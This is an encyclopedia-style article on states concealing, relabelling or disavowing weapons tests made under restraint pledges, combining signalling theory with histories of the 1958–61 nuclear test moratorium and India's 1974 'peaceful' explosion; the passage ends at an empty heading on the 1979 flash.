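# Concealed and disavowed capability demonstrations under pledges of restraint

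## Restraint pledges, capability demonstrations and the logic of signals

States and companies sometimes promise not to test, build, deploy or train something, then do some of it without saying so. Others do it in plain view and deny it, or admit it but call it something the promise allows. Most known or suspected cases involve nuclear weapons, missiles and military exercises, dating back to the 1958 nuclear test moratorium. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have more recently made similar promises, but it is unclear whether anything they have done fits this pattern.

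Demonstrating a capability ordinarily means letting others see it, so it is puzzling that anyone would pay for a demonstration and then hide or deny it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a device that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks, but has told nobody. The device works as a weapon, but it cannot deter an attack because the United States does not know it exists. Thomas Schelling, the economist who brought game theory into the study of nuclear strategy, makes the general point in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat cannot work on someone who cannot hear or understand it.

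Tests have uses that don't require an audience, and a rival government may clearly see an event that is hidden from the public. This explains much of what is odd about concealing or disavowing a test, but not all of it, because denial also has disadvantages, which signalling theory can roughly describe.

### Pledges and demonstrations

A restraint pledge is a public promise not to test, build, deploy or train something, or to do so more slowly. Pledges differ mainly in the formal commitments and checks that support them. A treaty has an agreed text and formal ratification, and sometimes provides for inspection. For example, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions and provides for inspectors to visit a suspected site. Political scientists disagree about how such agreements affect the states that join them. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*,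 describes two main explanations: that institutions commit their members, and that joining is itself a costly signal.

A moratorium is a suspension of an activity, usually voluntary and revocable. It is reciprocal when each side stops on condition that the other does. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) dates the start of one such moratorium to 31 March 1958, when the Soviet Union declared that it would halt nuclear tests if the United States and the United Kingdom halted theirs. The two sides had not negotiated in detail or signed a document, and neither could inspect the other. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, written while the moratorium was still in force and first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that it held because each side expected the other to abstain only as long as it did. He thought both had probably kept to it, "except possibly for the most easily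 disguised tests".

A unilateral promise has weaker backing, since one actor makes it without asking for anything in return and risks only its reputation. A corporate policy is a company's published rule for its own conduct, for example that it will stop training an AI model until certain safeguards are in place. Because the company wrote the rule, it can usually change it. In all four forms, the wording determines how much the pledge restrains. A promise not to deploy a weapon still allows testing, and a promise to go more slowly rules out almost nothing until a speed is specified.

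A capability demonstration is a test, exercise, operation or published result that shows what an actor can do, whether or not showing it was the purpose. Four kinds matter here, and they differ in what the actor owns up to:

- In an *announced* demonstration the actor admits both the event and its purpose.
- In a *relabelled* one the actor admits the event and gives it a permitted purpose, as when a government calls a nuclear explosion peaceful.
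- In a *disavowed* one other people observe the event, and the actor denies having done it, or denies what it was or what it was for.
- In an *undisclosed* one the actor neither announces nor acknowledges anything.

A demonstration can move between these categories. For example, an undisclosed test becomes a disavowed one when a rival publishes its seismic records and the tester issues a denial. The detection threshold is the size below which a monitoring system cannot reliably detect or identify an event. Attribution means establishing who was responsible, which may remain undone long after detection. Historians can study an undisclosed demonstration only if the secret got out, so the known cases over-represent poorly concealed ones.

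### Reasons for testing

The most obvious reason to test a weapon is to find out whether it works. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) lists what several countries might want from nuclear tests if no ban restrained them. The United States might try to make its weapons safer, study the effects of nuclear explosions, explore new designs, or check its repairs to ageing warheads. China might make its warheads smaller and lighter. India and Pakistan could perfect boosted and thermonuclear weapons, which yield far more destructive power from the same quantity of nuclear material. By the Academy's count, the United States had conducted more than 1,000 tests and China 45, while India and Pakistan claimed six each. Countries that had tested less therefore had more to learn from another test.

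The Academy also separates a test's direct effect on the tester's own weapons from its indirect effect on what other states decide to do. Only the indirect effect depends on other states learning of the test. A state that wants only the data therefore loses nothing by keeping the test secret, and has good reason to do so if it has promised not to test. But the need for secrecy limits the size of the explosion. The Academy notes that one full-yield test would confirm both that a foreign blueprint was genuine and that the state had copied it correctly, but that a test of that size might be too large to hide. A state may also have a working weapon without having tested it, since the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima was of a type that nobody had exploded before.

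Other motives require an audience. A government may want to frighten a rival, reassure an ally, or convince its own voters and legislators that it is not falling behind. A rival with seismometers and satellites may detect a test without being told, but voters depend on an announcement or a leak. A demonstration meant for a domestic audience fails if nobody at home hears about it, so domestic politics is an unlikely explanation for a test that the government has hidden thoroughly.

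States may also reveal capabilities to strengthen their position in bargaining. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu) identifies three reasons a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis: to substitute for direct military action, to lower the risk in a contest of brinkmanship, and to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. Similarly, when states negotiate limits, a promise to give up a weapon means little to a rival that doubts the weapon exists, so a state about to accept restraint may have good reason to demonstrate the weapon first. But the demonstration can reduce the weapon's military value by showing an adversary what to counter, a trade-off that *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2019) examines.

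One event can serve several of these ends, and the actor's own account is poor evidence of which one mattered. The circumstances are somewhat better evidence. A test meant to gather data will probably take place when the engineers are ready, while a test meant as a signal will probably take place when the diplomats need it, preferably somewhere the rival is already watching.

### Secret from whom

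An act can be secret from one audience and visible to another. Carson and Yarhi-Milo, in *Covert Communication*, challenge the common view that secret acts communicate nothing to other states. They cite Richard Nixon's bombing of Cambodia, which was meant to be hidden from the American public, as an episode suggesting that leaders use covert action to convey intentions and coerce adversaries. In their theory, as O'Rourke (2017) summarises it in *Article Review 76*, governments have a kind of backstage where rivals and local allies watch one another's covert operations and share a rough understanding of what the moves mean. The theory holds that covert acts persuade these observers because they use resources the state cannot recover, risk escalation by the other side, and expose the leader to trouble at home if the public finds out.

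A rival that discovers the secret may even help to keep it. ISSF's *Secret Wars*, a review of a later book by Carson, describes covert interventions that both sides knew about and neither would acknowledge. Carson attributes this silence to fear of escalation, because hawkish voters at home cannot demand a stronger response to an intervention they don't know about. The same reasoning could apply to a broken pledge. A government that detects a forbidden test may keep the evidence secret to avoid having to respond.

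O'Rourke accepts most of this but objects that covert action takes fewer resources and carries less risk than open action would, so a rival could read it as a sign of weakness. She counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and six overt ones, and she argues that in most of the covert cases Washington avoided open action because the stakes were too low to justify an invasion. Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that when a leader cannot realistically act in the open, observers will compare the covert act with doing nothing. A restraint pledge supports that answer because it gives the tester more to lose by testing openly, which gives the rival some reason to compare a hidden test with no test at all. But the rival might just as well conclude that the tester is nervous about exposure and would retreat if exposed.

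She also asks how anyone can tell that a covert act is meant as a message. This matters less for weapons tests than for interventions, because a seismic record of a nuclear explosion is evidence that the device works, whatever its makers intended.

### Costly signals

Any actor can claim to be strong, and weak actors have the most to gain from doing so. The theory of costly signals concerns acts that are persuasive because an actor without the capability or the resolve would find them too difficult or damaging to perform.

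Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, worked out the underlying logic with an example about a house. A buyer values it at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves nothing, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,001 would now cost him $21,001 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has gained bargaining power by limiting his own choices. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, presents the same idea as Schelling's answer to the problem of how to make America's post-1945 threats to defend its interests abroad believable.

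A government can stake its reputation instead of money. In a passage on secrecy and publicity, Schelling adds that this works only if other people know both what the negotiator first demanded and what he finally accepted.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist, extended the argument from bargaining to the interpretation of foreign governments. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* recounts that *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) distinguished signals, which an actor can send easily, from indices, which are behaviour that would demand too much of the actor to fake or is too closely tied to what the actor is. A nuclear explosion of any size is close to a pure index of capability because a state without a working device cannot produce one, although a large conventional explosion might be hard to distinguish from a very small nuclear one using a distant seismometer.

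Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, divided costly signals into two types, and this is the distinction that matters most for hidden demonstrations. A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, and the money is gone whatever happens next. Or a leader can tie hands by arranging to suffer later if he fails to follow through, usually through audience costs, the penalty that a domestic public imposes on a leader who makes a threat and then backs down. A leader who ties hands incurs no cost as long as nobody challenges the threat. In Fearon's models leaders never bluff with either type, and they do better on average by tying hands, although doing so carries a greater risk of war. Fearon listed as a puzzle why the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to operate in every real case.

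*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) traces costly signalling back to the economist Michael Spence and argues that Fearon's scheme omits two types of cost. A cost can fall now or later, and it can be fixed or depend on what the signaller does next, which makes four combinations. Sunk costs fall now and are fixed; tied-hands costs fall later and depend on backing down. Quek adds instalment costs, which are fixed but fall later (the upkeep of a foreign base), and reducible costs, which the signaller incurs now and can recoup by carrying out the threat. In his experiments, sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs made a threat more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when low. If that result carries over to weapons testing, a demonstration small enough to hide may also cost the tester too little to convince anyone of its resolve.

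In these terms, a weapons test is mostly a sunk cost, because the state has spent the money, used the material and risked failure before anyone reacts. If the state then announces the test and says what the weapon is for, it can also tie its hands by giving its public and its allies something to hold it to. Denial removes this second effect, since no audience can punish a leader for abandoning a commitment it never heard about, and a leader who has denied having a capability has a ready excuse for not using it. The sunk cost still works as a signal, but only to those who detected the test. Quek makes a similar point about troops, noting that a mobilisation creates audience costs unless the state keeps it perfectly secret.

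A public pledge not to test also ties a state's hands, because the state will lose face if it is caught testing. Secrecy therefore deprives a demonstration of an audience but protects the state from the audience its pledge created. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much each audience matters and on what the state is trying to prove. Fearon's leaders signal their interests, meaning what they would be willing to fight for. If a rival sees a hidden test, the test is good evidence of the state's capability but much weaker evidence of what it would do.

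### Attribution in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how much a test's value as a signal depends on attribution. A state is either strong or weak, and its rival does not know which. A convincing test uses 1 unit of resources for a strong state and 6 for a weak one, because the weak state has to buy or improvise what it lacks. Being believed strong is worth 4 units to either state.

If the rival always attributes the test correctly, a strong state loses 1 and gains 4 by testing, so it tests. A weak state would lose 6 to gain 4, so it does not test. The rival can therefore infer from a test that the state is strong. If the tester hides or denies the test, so that the rival attributes it with a probability of only 0.4, the expected gain drops to 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, which still exceeds the strong state's loss. At a probability of 0.2, the expected gain is 0.8, and neither state will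 test for the sake of the signal. The strong state breaks even at 0.25.

| Probability of attribution | Expected gain | Strong state's net | Weak state's net | Rival's estimate that the state is strong, after seeing nothing (30% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.0 | +3.0 | −2.0 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | +0.6 | −4.4 | about 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −5.2 | 30% |

An actor that tests even when attribution is this unlikely must have a motive other than signalling. If the data alone are worth 0.5 to a strong state, for example, its total gain at 0.2 is 1.3 and it will test after all. Signalling is therefore a less plausible motive the better an actor has hidden a demonstration.

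The last column shows what a rival can infer from silence. Suppose 30 of 100 states are strong and the chance of attribution is 0.4. All 30 strong states test, and the rival catches 12 and misses 18. The 70 weak states do not test. The rival therefore sees no test from 88 states, of which 18, or about 20%, are strong. Silence has lowered its estimate that a state is strong only from 30% to 20%, whereas if attribution were certain, the estimate would fall to zero. When the chance of attribution is 0.2, no state tests in order to signal, so the rival learns nothing from silence.

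In the example, the tester gets either the whole benefit or none of it. If the benefit instead rises in proportion to the rival's estimate, a state that shows nothing already gets about a fifth of it. The gain from testing at 0.4 is then about 1.3 rather than 1.6, but the strong state still tests.

The arithmetic so far leaves out the pledge. Suppose that a state loses 2 if the public believes it has broken its pledge. An announced test now leaves a strong state with 4 − 1 − 2 = 1. Suppose instead that the state denies the test, and that the rival's intelligence service attributes it to the state with probability 0.8 and the public does so with probability 0.2. The expected gain is 3.2, the expected penalty 0.4 and the cost of the test 1, which leaves 1.8. Denial is then better than either announcement or abstention, and a weak state would still lose by imitating it. In at least some cases,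 then, the answer to the opening puzzle is that a state may hide a demonstration from one audience precisely because it expects another to see through the concealment. However, this result is not robust. If the rival's probability of attribution falls to 0.5, denial yields only 0.6, and a state determined to test would do better to announce the test.

Real observers also draw conclusions from indirect evidence. In *Cover Stories*, Joseph and Malis (2026) model a government that can act in public, in secret, or both. The secret act is exposed only with some probability, but the audience also knows the government's aims and capabilities and sees the outcome. Where exposure is unlikely, a lack of evidence stops being reassuring, and a government that gets its way while apparently doing nothing is suspected anyway. It may then take a visible but ineffective action as a cover story, to provide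 another explanation for the outcome. Their main case is the American operation against the president of Guatemala in 1954. Relabelling a test serves a related purpose, but it offers an innocent account of the event itself, while their cover stories rely on a separate public act. In both cases the account has to be believable, which is much easier for a government with a real civilian programme to point to.

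Each case raises four questions. What did the actor pledge, in what words, and to whom? What did it do, and how good is the evidence? Who knew at the time, given that a rival's intelligence service may have known years before the public? Did the pledge later lapse, survive or become a treaty, and did the demonstration contribute to that outcome?

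## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, then the only states with nuclear weapons, stopped testing them. They signed no treaty and admitted no inspectors. During the halt, which lasted almost three years, the United States secretly carried out very small nuclear experiments, and the Soviet Union secretly prepared a large series of tests, which it then announced.

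### What the three governments promised

According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the three countries exploded 231 weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. Public alarm about radioactive fallout grew with the number of explosions. In the summer of 1958, after Moscow's conditional halt in March, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to verify a ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Nobody built the posts, so each government had to rely on its own instruments and spies.

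President Eisenhower made his promise on 22 August, the day after the experts finished. *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (Eisenhower, 1958) later restated that the United States would withhold tests for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to open the negotiations on 31 October but did not agree to stop testing by then. All three countries hurried through tests in September and October, and the Soviet Union carried out two more in early November. Eisenhower's pledge then left him free to test again, but he held off, and so did the Soviet Union after those two explosions. Britain had an additional reason to take part because Eisenhower had agreed to give it the weapon design information that its prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wanted.

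Eisenhower extended the suspension to the end of 1959. As that date approached, Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* reported, Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York called for new tests, perhaps underground. The Pentagon also wanted to test, but Vice President Nixon pointed out that an upcoming summit meeting and presidential trip to Russia made it a bad time to announce a test programme. Eisenhower compromised. His *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) said that the moratorium would expire on 31 December and that the United States would then consider itself free to resume testing. It promised only that the country would not do so "without announcing our intention in advance". Meanwhile, the United States would continue weapons research and "laboratory-type experimentation".

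France, which had made no pledge to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and three more by the end of April 1961. Because France was an ally of the United States and Britain, the Soviet Union could argue that the West as a whole had not stopped testing, although those two countries had joined the moratorium and were not exploding weapons.

### Secret experiments at Los Alamos

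Eisenhower had already agreed to a secret programme of laboratory experiments when he mentioned such experiments. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes the programme from inside Los Alamos, the New Mexico weapons laboratory that did most of the work.

The programme arose from a safety problem. A fission bomb uses conventional explosive to squeeze uranium or plutonium until it sustains a chain reaction. Most early bombs kept some or all of the nuclear material away from the explosive until it was needed, so an accident could set off the explosive without causing a nuclear explosion. The boosted designs first tested in 1955 made this difficult. Their designers aimed instead for "one-point safety", meaning that a detonation starting at any single point in the explosive will release no appreciable nuclear energy. In June 1959 two Los Alamos designers, Robert Osborne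 and Arthur Sayer, reported that the result of such a detonation seemed to depend critically on where it started, so weapons that had passed their safety tests might be unsafe. The finding cast doubt on the safety of four systems that had entered service in 1958, and the military stopped producing some of them.

The laboratory would normally have settled the question with nuclear tests. Instead, it proposed "hydronuclear" experiments, which combine the explosive of a real weapon with far too little nuclear material for a nuclear explosion. The first firing in a series contained too little material for any reaction to occur. The team then added material in small steps until it detected a reaction beginning to multiply, which let it assess how safe the complete weapon was.

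John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons laboratories, told Eisenhower in December 1959 that no experiment in the series would release more energy than a pound of high explosive. Eisenhower approved the series, and Los Alamos learned of his approval in a message dated 31 December, two days after his public statement. The laboratory fired the first experiment underground on 12 January 1960 and completed 35 before the programme ended in 1961. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, carried out fewer in Nevada. The largest Los Alamos experiment, in June 1961, released nuclear energy equivalent to four-tenths of a pound of high explosive. The smallest underground explosion that the Geneva experts had expected their network to detect reliably was some 25 million times larger.

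According to the message of 31 December, this kind of experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the terms of the moratorium. Those terms did not settle the matter, because nobody had discussed such small experiments when the moratorium began. Thorn and Westervelt also argue on physical grounds that a nuclear explosion should release at least as much nuclear energy per gram as high explosive releases chemically, and that these experiments released far less. Their threshold is reasonable, but they had to set it themselves because no official definition existed. The few experiments that produced a self-sustaining chain reaction would have violated the zero-yield standard of the later test ban.

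Besides safety data, the programme gave the laboratory measurements of how nuclear materials behave under compression, and it kept together some of the people and skills that full-scale testing would need. Thorn and Westervelt maintain that such experiments contribute essentially nothing to the design of new boosted weapons. They had some interest in saying so, since they argue that a country dependent on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble when it cannot test. But the physics supports their claim, because boosting starts only after the device has released considerable fission energy. The experiments also improved safety by leading the laboratory to modify one type of weapon. When a B-52 bomber later crashed at Palomares in Spain, the explosive in one of the modified weapons detonated without any nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that the unmodified weapon would have been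 more than a thousand times as likely to produce a significant nuclear explosion.

The definition of a laboratory experiment could change, however. In August 1961 McCone's successor, Glenn Seaborg, argued that the Soviet Union might be running laboratory tests under a much higher limit. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council*, President Kennedy then authorised experiments of up to one ton of TNT equivalent, about 2,000 times McCone's ceiling. At the same meeting John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, quoted a remark Khrushchev had made to him about chemical explosions: "it all depends on what you mean by testing". No Los Alamos experiment came close to the one-ton limit.

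These experiments could not have deterred anyone. Officials had planned to keep an announcement ready in case they needed one, but almost nobody outside Los Alamos noticed the programme until George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, mentioned it in a memoir in 1976. Since there was practically no chance that anyone would trace the experiments to the United States, it must have run them for the data. In 1960 Schelling had allowed for an exception for the most easily disguised tests, and his own government's experiments fit it.

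### The Soviet return to testing

In July 1961, Khrushchev decided to end the moratorium and announced the decision at a special meeting in the Kremlin. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, a leading Soviet weapons designer, was the only person there to object openly, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. He argued that new tests would have little technical value and would damage international security. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Union*, Khrushchev ordered Sakharov on 10 July to produce a bomb of 100 megatons (100 million tons of TNT). Sakharov's team had to have it ready for a test series starting in September, to give the series the greatest possible political impact.

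The Soviet news agency TASS broadcast the announcement on the evening of 30 August, Washington time, and the first explosion followed on 1 September. American acoustic sensors picked it up almost at once. Kennedy and Macmillan responded on 3 September by proposing an atmospheric test ban that each country would monitor with its own equipment. By 5 September the Soviet Union had exploded two more weapons. In late November Herbert Scoville, a CIA scientist, put the total at "almost fifty".

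Khrushchev also announced the largest explosion in advance, at a congress of the Soviet Communist Party in October. The United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution urging him not to go ahead. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) describes the bomb as the size of a small school bus and the most powerful ever built. Two of its designers, Viktor Adamsky and Yuri Smirnov, recalled the test of 30 October in the Wilson Center's *CWIHP Bulletin 4* (1994). The bomb fell by parachute from a height of 10,500 metres and exploded at 4,000 metres above the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya with a force of 50 megatons. People could see the flash through cloud 1,000 kilometres away, and the pressure wave circled the earth three times. A minister and a marshal, both congress delegates, watched from an aircraft and telegraphed Khrushchev that the test had succeeded and that they were returning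 to the congress. The designers had replaced fissionable material with lead, which held the explosion to about half of the bomb's full power.

Khrushchev's demonstration was highly public and very different from what Los Alamos had been doing. The National WWII Museum's *Tsar Bomba* notes that nobody could have concealed a test of this size and that he intended it to shock the world. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes a bomb so large as virtually useless in war. But Khrushchev had told McCloy that 100-megaton bombs were an economical way to use his large rockets, so he may have believed they had a military purpose too.

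The rest of the series certainly had a technical purpose as well as being for show. A Soviet diplomat, Igor Usatchev, complained to an American colleague in September 1961 that the United States had tested over a hundred weapons to the Soviet Union's 70 (the true American figure was closer to 200). The Soviet Union therefore had more to learn from each new test. American analysts later found signs of boosting in over half of the small explosions from which they had collected debris, according to the Office of the Historian's *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group, January 16*. Seaborg thought the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in some aspects of thermonuclear technology and perhaps passed it.

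The Soviet test series had mixed results as an attempt to intimidate. Kennedy took the early tests personally and told Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, that the Soviets had "spit in our eye three times" and that Khrushchev wanted to seem to have the Americans on the run. He ordered American tests in response. Officers of the American Joint Staff who discussed Soviet motives on 14 September were unperturbed, because they thought Khrushchev must know that the United States could already destroy his country. American officials concluded from the tests that Soviet weapons were improving, but learned little about whether Khrushchev would risk war over West Berlin, the subject of that summer's crisis.

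### What American intelligence had seen

Before the announcement, American officials had worried more about secret Soviet tests than about an open break. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, told Kennedy in April 1961 that detecting a low-yield Soviet test would be a "matter of luck". In July a panel of scientists under Wolfgang Panofsky reported that it did not know whether the Soviet Union had tested since November 1958. The *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, published by the Office of the Historian, mentions some suspicious activity, which the panel considered equally compatible with work unrelated to nuclear tests. At least two panel members, Kistiakowsky and Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, knew that the United States was secretly conducting small experiments of its own.

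The Pentagon drew a more alarming conclusion from the same lack of evidence. In *Letter From the Director of Defense Research and Engineering (Brown)*, Brown agreed that nobody could tell whether the Soviet Union had been testing in secret, and therefore thought it "prudent to assume" that it might have been. The assumption is defensible as military planning, but a lack of seismic signals can't disprove it, since a tester might always muffle an explosion in a large cavity. None of these assessments identified a Soviet explosion after November 1958.

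The government learned of the resumption through intelligence channels shortly before TASS broadcast it, too late to prepare any tests. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that officials began drafting a response before the broadcast and released it about two hours afterward.

In a discussion reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, Scoville inferred the timing of Soviet preparations from the test series itself. He thought the Soviet Union had probably been arranging the logistics since the spring of 1961 and had probably begun the heavy build-up in the north only in July. Design work, he said, had obviously continued vigorously since 1958. If he was right about the spring, the practical preparations began before Khrushchev told his scientists of the decision. Khrushchev may have decided earlier than the Kremlin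 meeting suggests, or he may have ordered preparations to keep the option open.

### The charge of deception

A common interpretation of these events is that the Soviet Union used the moratorium to deceive the West, keeping it idle with talks in Geneva while preparing its own bombs, then testing before the Americans could catch up. Some evidence supports this. Soviet preparations must have overlapped with the negotiations for months, and the Soviet Union gave about a day's notice before it resumed testing. The United States was not ready to follow. Thorn and Westervelt recall that much of the testing expertise at Los Alamos had moved to other work within a year of the halt, and the United States did not resume atmospheric tests until nearly eight months after the Soviet Union did.

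The moratorium banned tests but not preparations for them. Eisenhower had said openly that American weapons research would continue. In late July 1961 Kennedy decided to prepare for tests that would take place no earlier than 1962. In early August, before the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, he told the National Security Council that "we should clearly resume testing fairly soon". He delayed mainly because of opinion at the United Nations. Both governments were therefore privately preparing to end a public commitment, and the Soviet Union was further along. In November Kennedy's advisers discussed whether a treaty could ban preparations, but they could think of no provision that would do so.

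The moratorium is better described as a revocable promise that was openly revoked, although this is a little generous to Moscow. The Soviet Union had originally made its halt conditional on Western restraint, and neither the United States nor Britain had exploded a weapon during the moratorium. Moscow could cite French tests and American military superiority, and its negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin did cite the latter later that year, but neither was a breach by the two Western governments that had made promises. Khrushchev concealed his intentions, but there is no good evidence that he concealed any explosions. The secret experiments that historians can document from these years were American.

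The Soviet Union had prepared in secret to resume testing and then withdrawn from the moratorium. Better detection would have been the remedy for cheating, but the United States could protect itself against this kind of withdrawal only by staying ready to test, which Seaborg thought was not feasible under a treaty. After the moratorium collapsed, Secretary of State Dean Rusk insisted that Washington would not accept another unpoliced one while negotiations continued.

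### From renewed tests to a treaty

Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September 1961. He wanted the first to be larger than the first Soviet explosion, to avoid unfavourable comment about American power, but the test on 15 September yielded only 2.6 kilotons. Underground testing was slow and gave poorer measurements, and his military advisers pressed for tests in the atmosphere. The State Department had already told its diplomats to attack the Soviet 50-megaton test for its size without ruling out American tests in the atmosphere. Macmillan doubted that the West had to respond with atmospheric tests of its own, though he eventually let the Americans use Christmas Island in the Pacific.

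The American series ran from 25 April to 3 November 1962. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that Kennedy asked for a short interval between announcement and testing to limit publicity, and worried that someone might photograph a mushroom cloud. He needed the tests for weapons development and could not have hidden them.

Talks on a complete test ban kept failing over inspections. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors to determine whether they were earthquakes or explosions. It asked for 20 visits a year in 1960, later lowered that to between eight and ten, and would privately have accepted five. Khrushchev offered two or three and regarded anything more as spying. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

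A partial ban avoided the dispute over inspections. Eisenhower had proposed one in 1959, and Kennedy and Macmillan did so again during the first week of Soviet tests. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, reasoned in 1962 that if underground testing remained legal, the United States would not have to worry about Soviet cheating underground. The Cuban missile crisis that October made Kennedy and Khrushchev keener to agree, and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June 1963 helped to restart the talks. When negotiators met in Moscow in July, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, and they turned at once to a treaty covering the atmosphere, outer space and underwater. The American draft contained an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions and a procedure for withdrawal. The Soviet side objected to both, and the Americans gave up the exception to keep the withdrawal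 procedure. Like the moratorium, the new commitment was revocable, but it set out how a state could leave.

The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August 1963, and the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The United States began preparing larger underground tests that month. France and China refused to sign. China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964, and both countries went on to test in the atmosphere for years. Some later American and Soviet underground explosions leaked radioactive material across national borders, which may have broken the treaty. The National Security Archive (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" that spared both superpowers public criticism over these leaks.

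## India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion of 1974 and the unexplained flash of 1979

India, Israel and South Africa all joined the 1963 treaty, which allowed nuclear tests only underground. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground and said that it was not a weapon. Everyone accepted that this was a nuclear explosion, but they disagreed about what to call it. On 22 September 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash that looked like a small nuclear explosion in the open air, somewhere in the oceans south of Africa. American officials could not agree on whether there had been an explosion, and no government has admitted causing the flash.

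### India's promise and its test

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States agreed to sell it heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. The reactor, called CIRUS, started up near Bombay in 1960. India had promised both suppliers to use what they provided only for peaceful purposes, but neither agreement gave inspectors the right to check or specified whether a nuclear explosion could be peaceful. CIRUS produced plutonium suitable for bombs, and India extracted it from the spent fuel in its own plant.

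The question was a serious one at the time, because both superpowers were experimenting with nuclear explosions for digging canals and releasing natural gas. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) promised its members the benefits of such explosions. But it also forbade states without nuclear weapons to make any nuclear explosive device, since one built for excavation could also be used as a weapon. India refused to sign. In 1970 the United States told India that using American heavy water to make an explosive would break their agreement. The following year Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned his Indian counterpart, Indira Gandhi, that an explosion using Canadian material would make Canada reconsider its nuclear cooperation. Gandhi declined to discuss a hypothetical case. India therefore knew well before the test that its suppliers would not accept its description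 of the explosion as peaceful.

The device contained about six kilograms of plutonium from CIRUS and worked the same way as the Nagasaki bomb. Indian scientists fired it about 100 metres below the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan. Only a small circle knew of the preparations, and American intelligence gave no warning. Afterwards India's Atomic Energy Commission announced a peaceful nuclear explosion experiment, linked it to mining and earth-moving, and said that India had no intention of making nuclear weapons. It claimed a yield of 12 kilotons. Most independent estimates are lower, ranging from about 4 to 10 kilotons, partly because the seismic signal from an explosion of a given size depends on the surrounding rock. Even an explosion at the low end of that range would have shown that India could build a fission bomb.

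Raja Ramanna, the physicist who led the work, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb and that the test had not been all that peaceful. The official description fit India's policy better than it fit the device, since India did not test again for 24 years and seems to have had no weapon ready for delivery by aircraft until at least the late 1980s. By calling the test peaceful, the government could show its capability to China and Pakistan without committing itself to building an arsenal. The announcement was also popular at home, where Gandhi was facing a national railway strike. Historians disagree about how much domestic politics influenced her, but such a motive is possible because the public heard about the test at once.

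### The consequences for India and its suppliers

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. The United States at first reacted mildly. But the test had shown that a country could make a bomb from civilian supplies without openly renouncing its promises, and the main exporters began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common rules. Their group, later known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, included the Soviet Union and also France, which had not joined the NPT. Its published guidelines of 1978 required buyers to promise not to use the supplies for any nuclear explosive, which removed the ambiguity India had relied on.

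The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, also of 1978, went further by making most American nuclear exports to states without recognised nuclear weapons conditional on international inspection of all their nuclear activities, including facilities they had built themselves. India refused, and the United States stopped supplying fuel for the power station it had built at Tarapur. France took over the supply in the early 1980s, which reduced the effect on India.

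Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had already decided to pursue a bomb in January 1972, a month after his country's defeat by India. The Indian test made the Pakistani programme more urgent. In 1974 Abdul Qadir Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, wrote to Bhutto offering his help, and he later brought home designs for centrifuges to enrich uranium. On 11 and 13 May 1998 India announced tests of five devices and openly called them weapons. Pakistan tested its own before the end of the month. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, told parliament that India had already demonstrated its nuclear capability in 1974.

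### Two pulses of light

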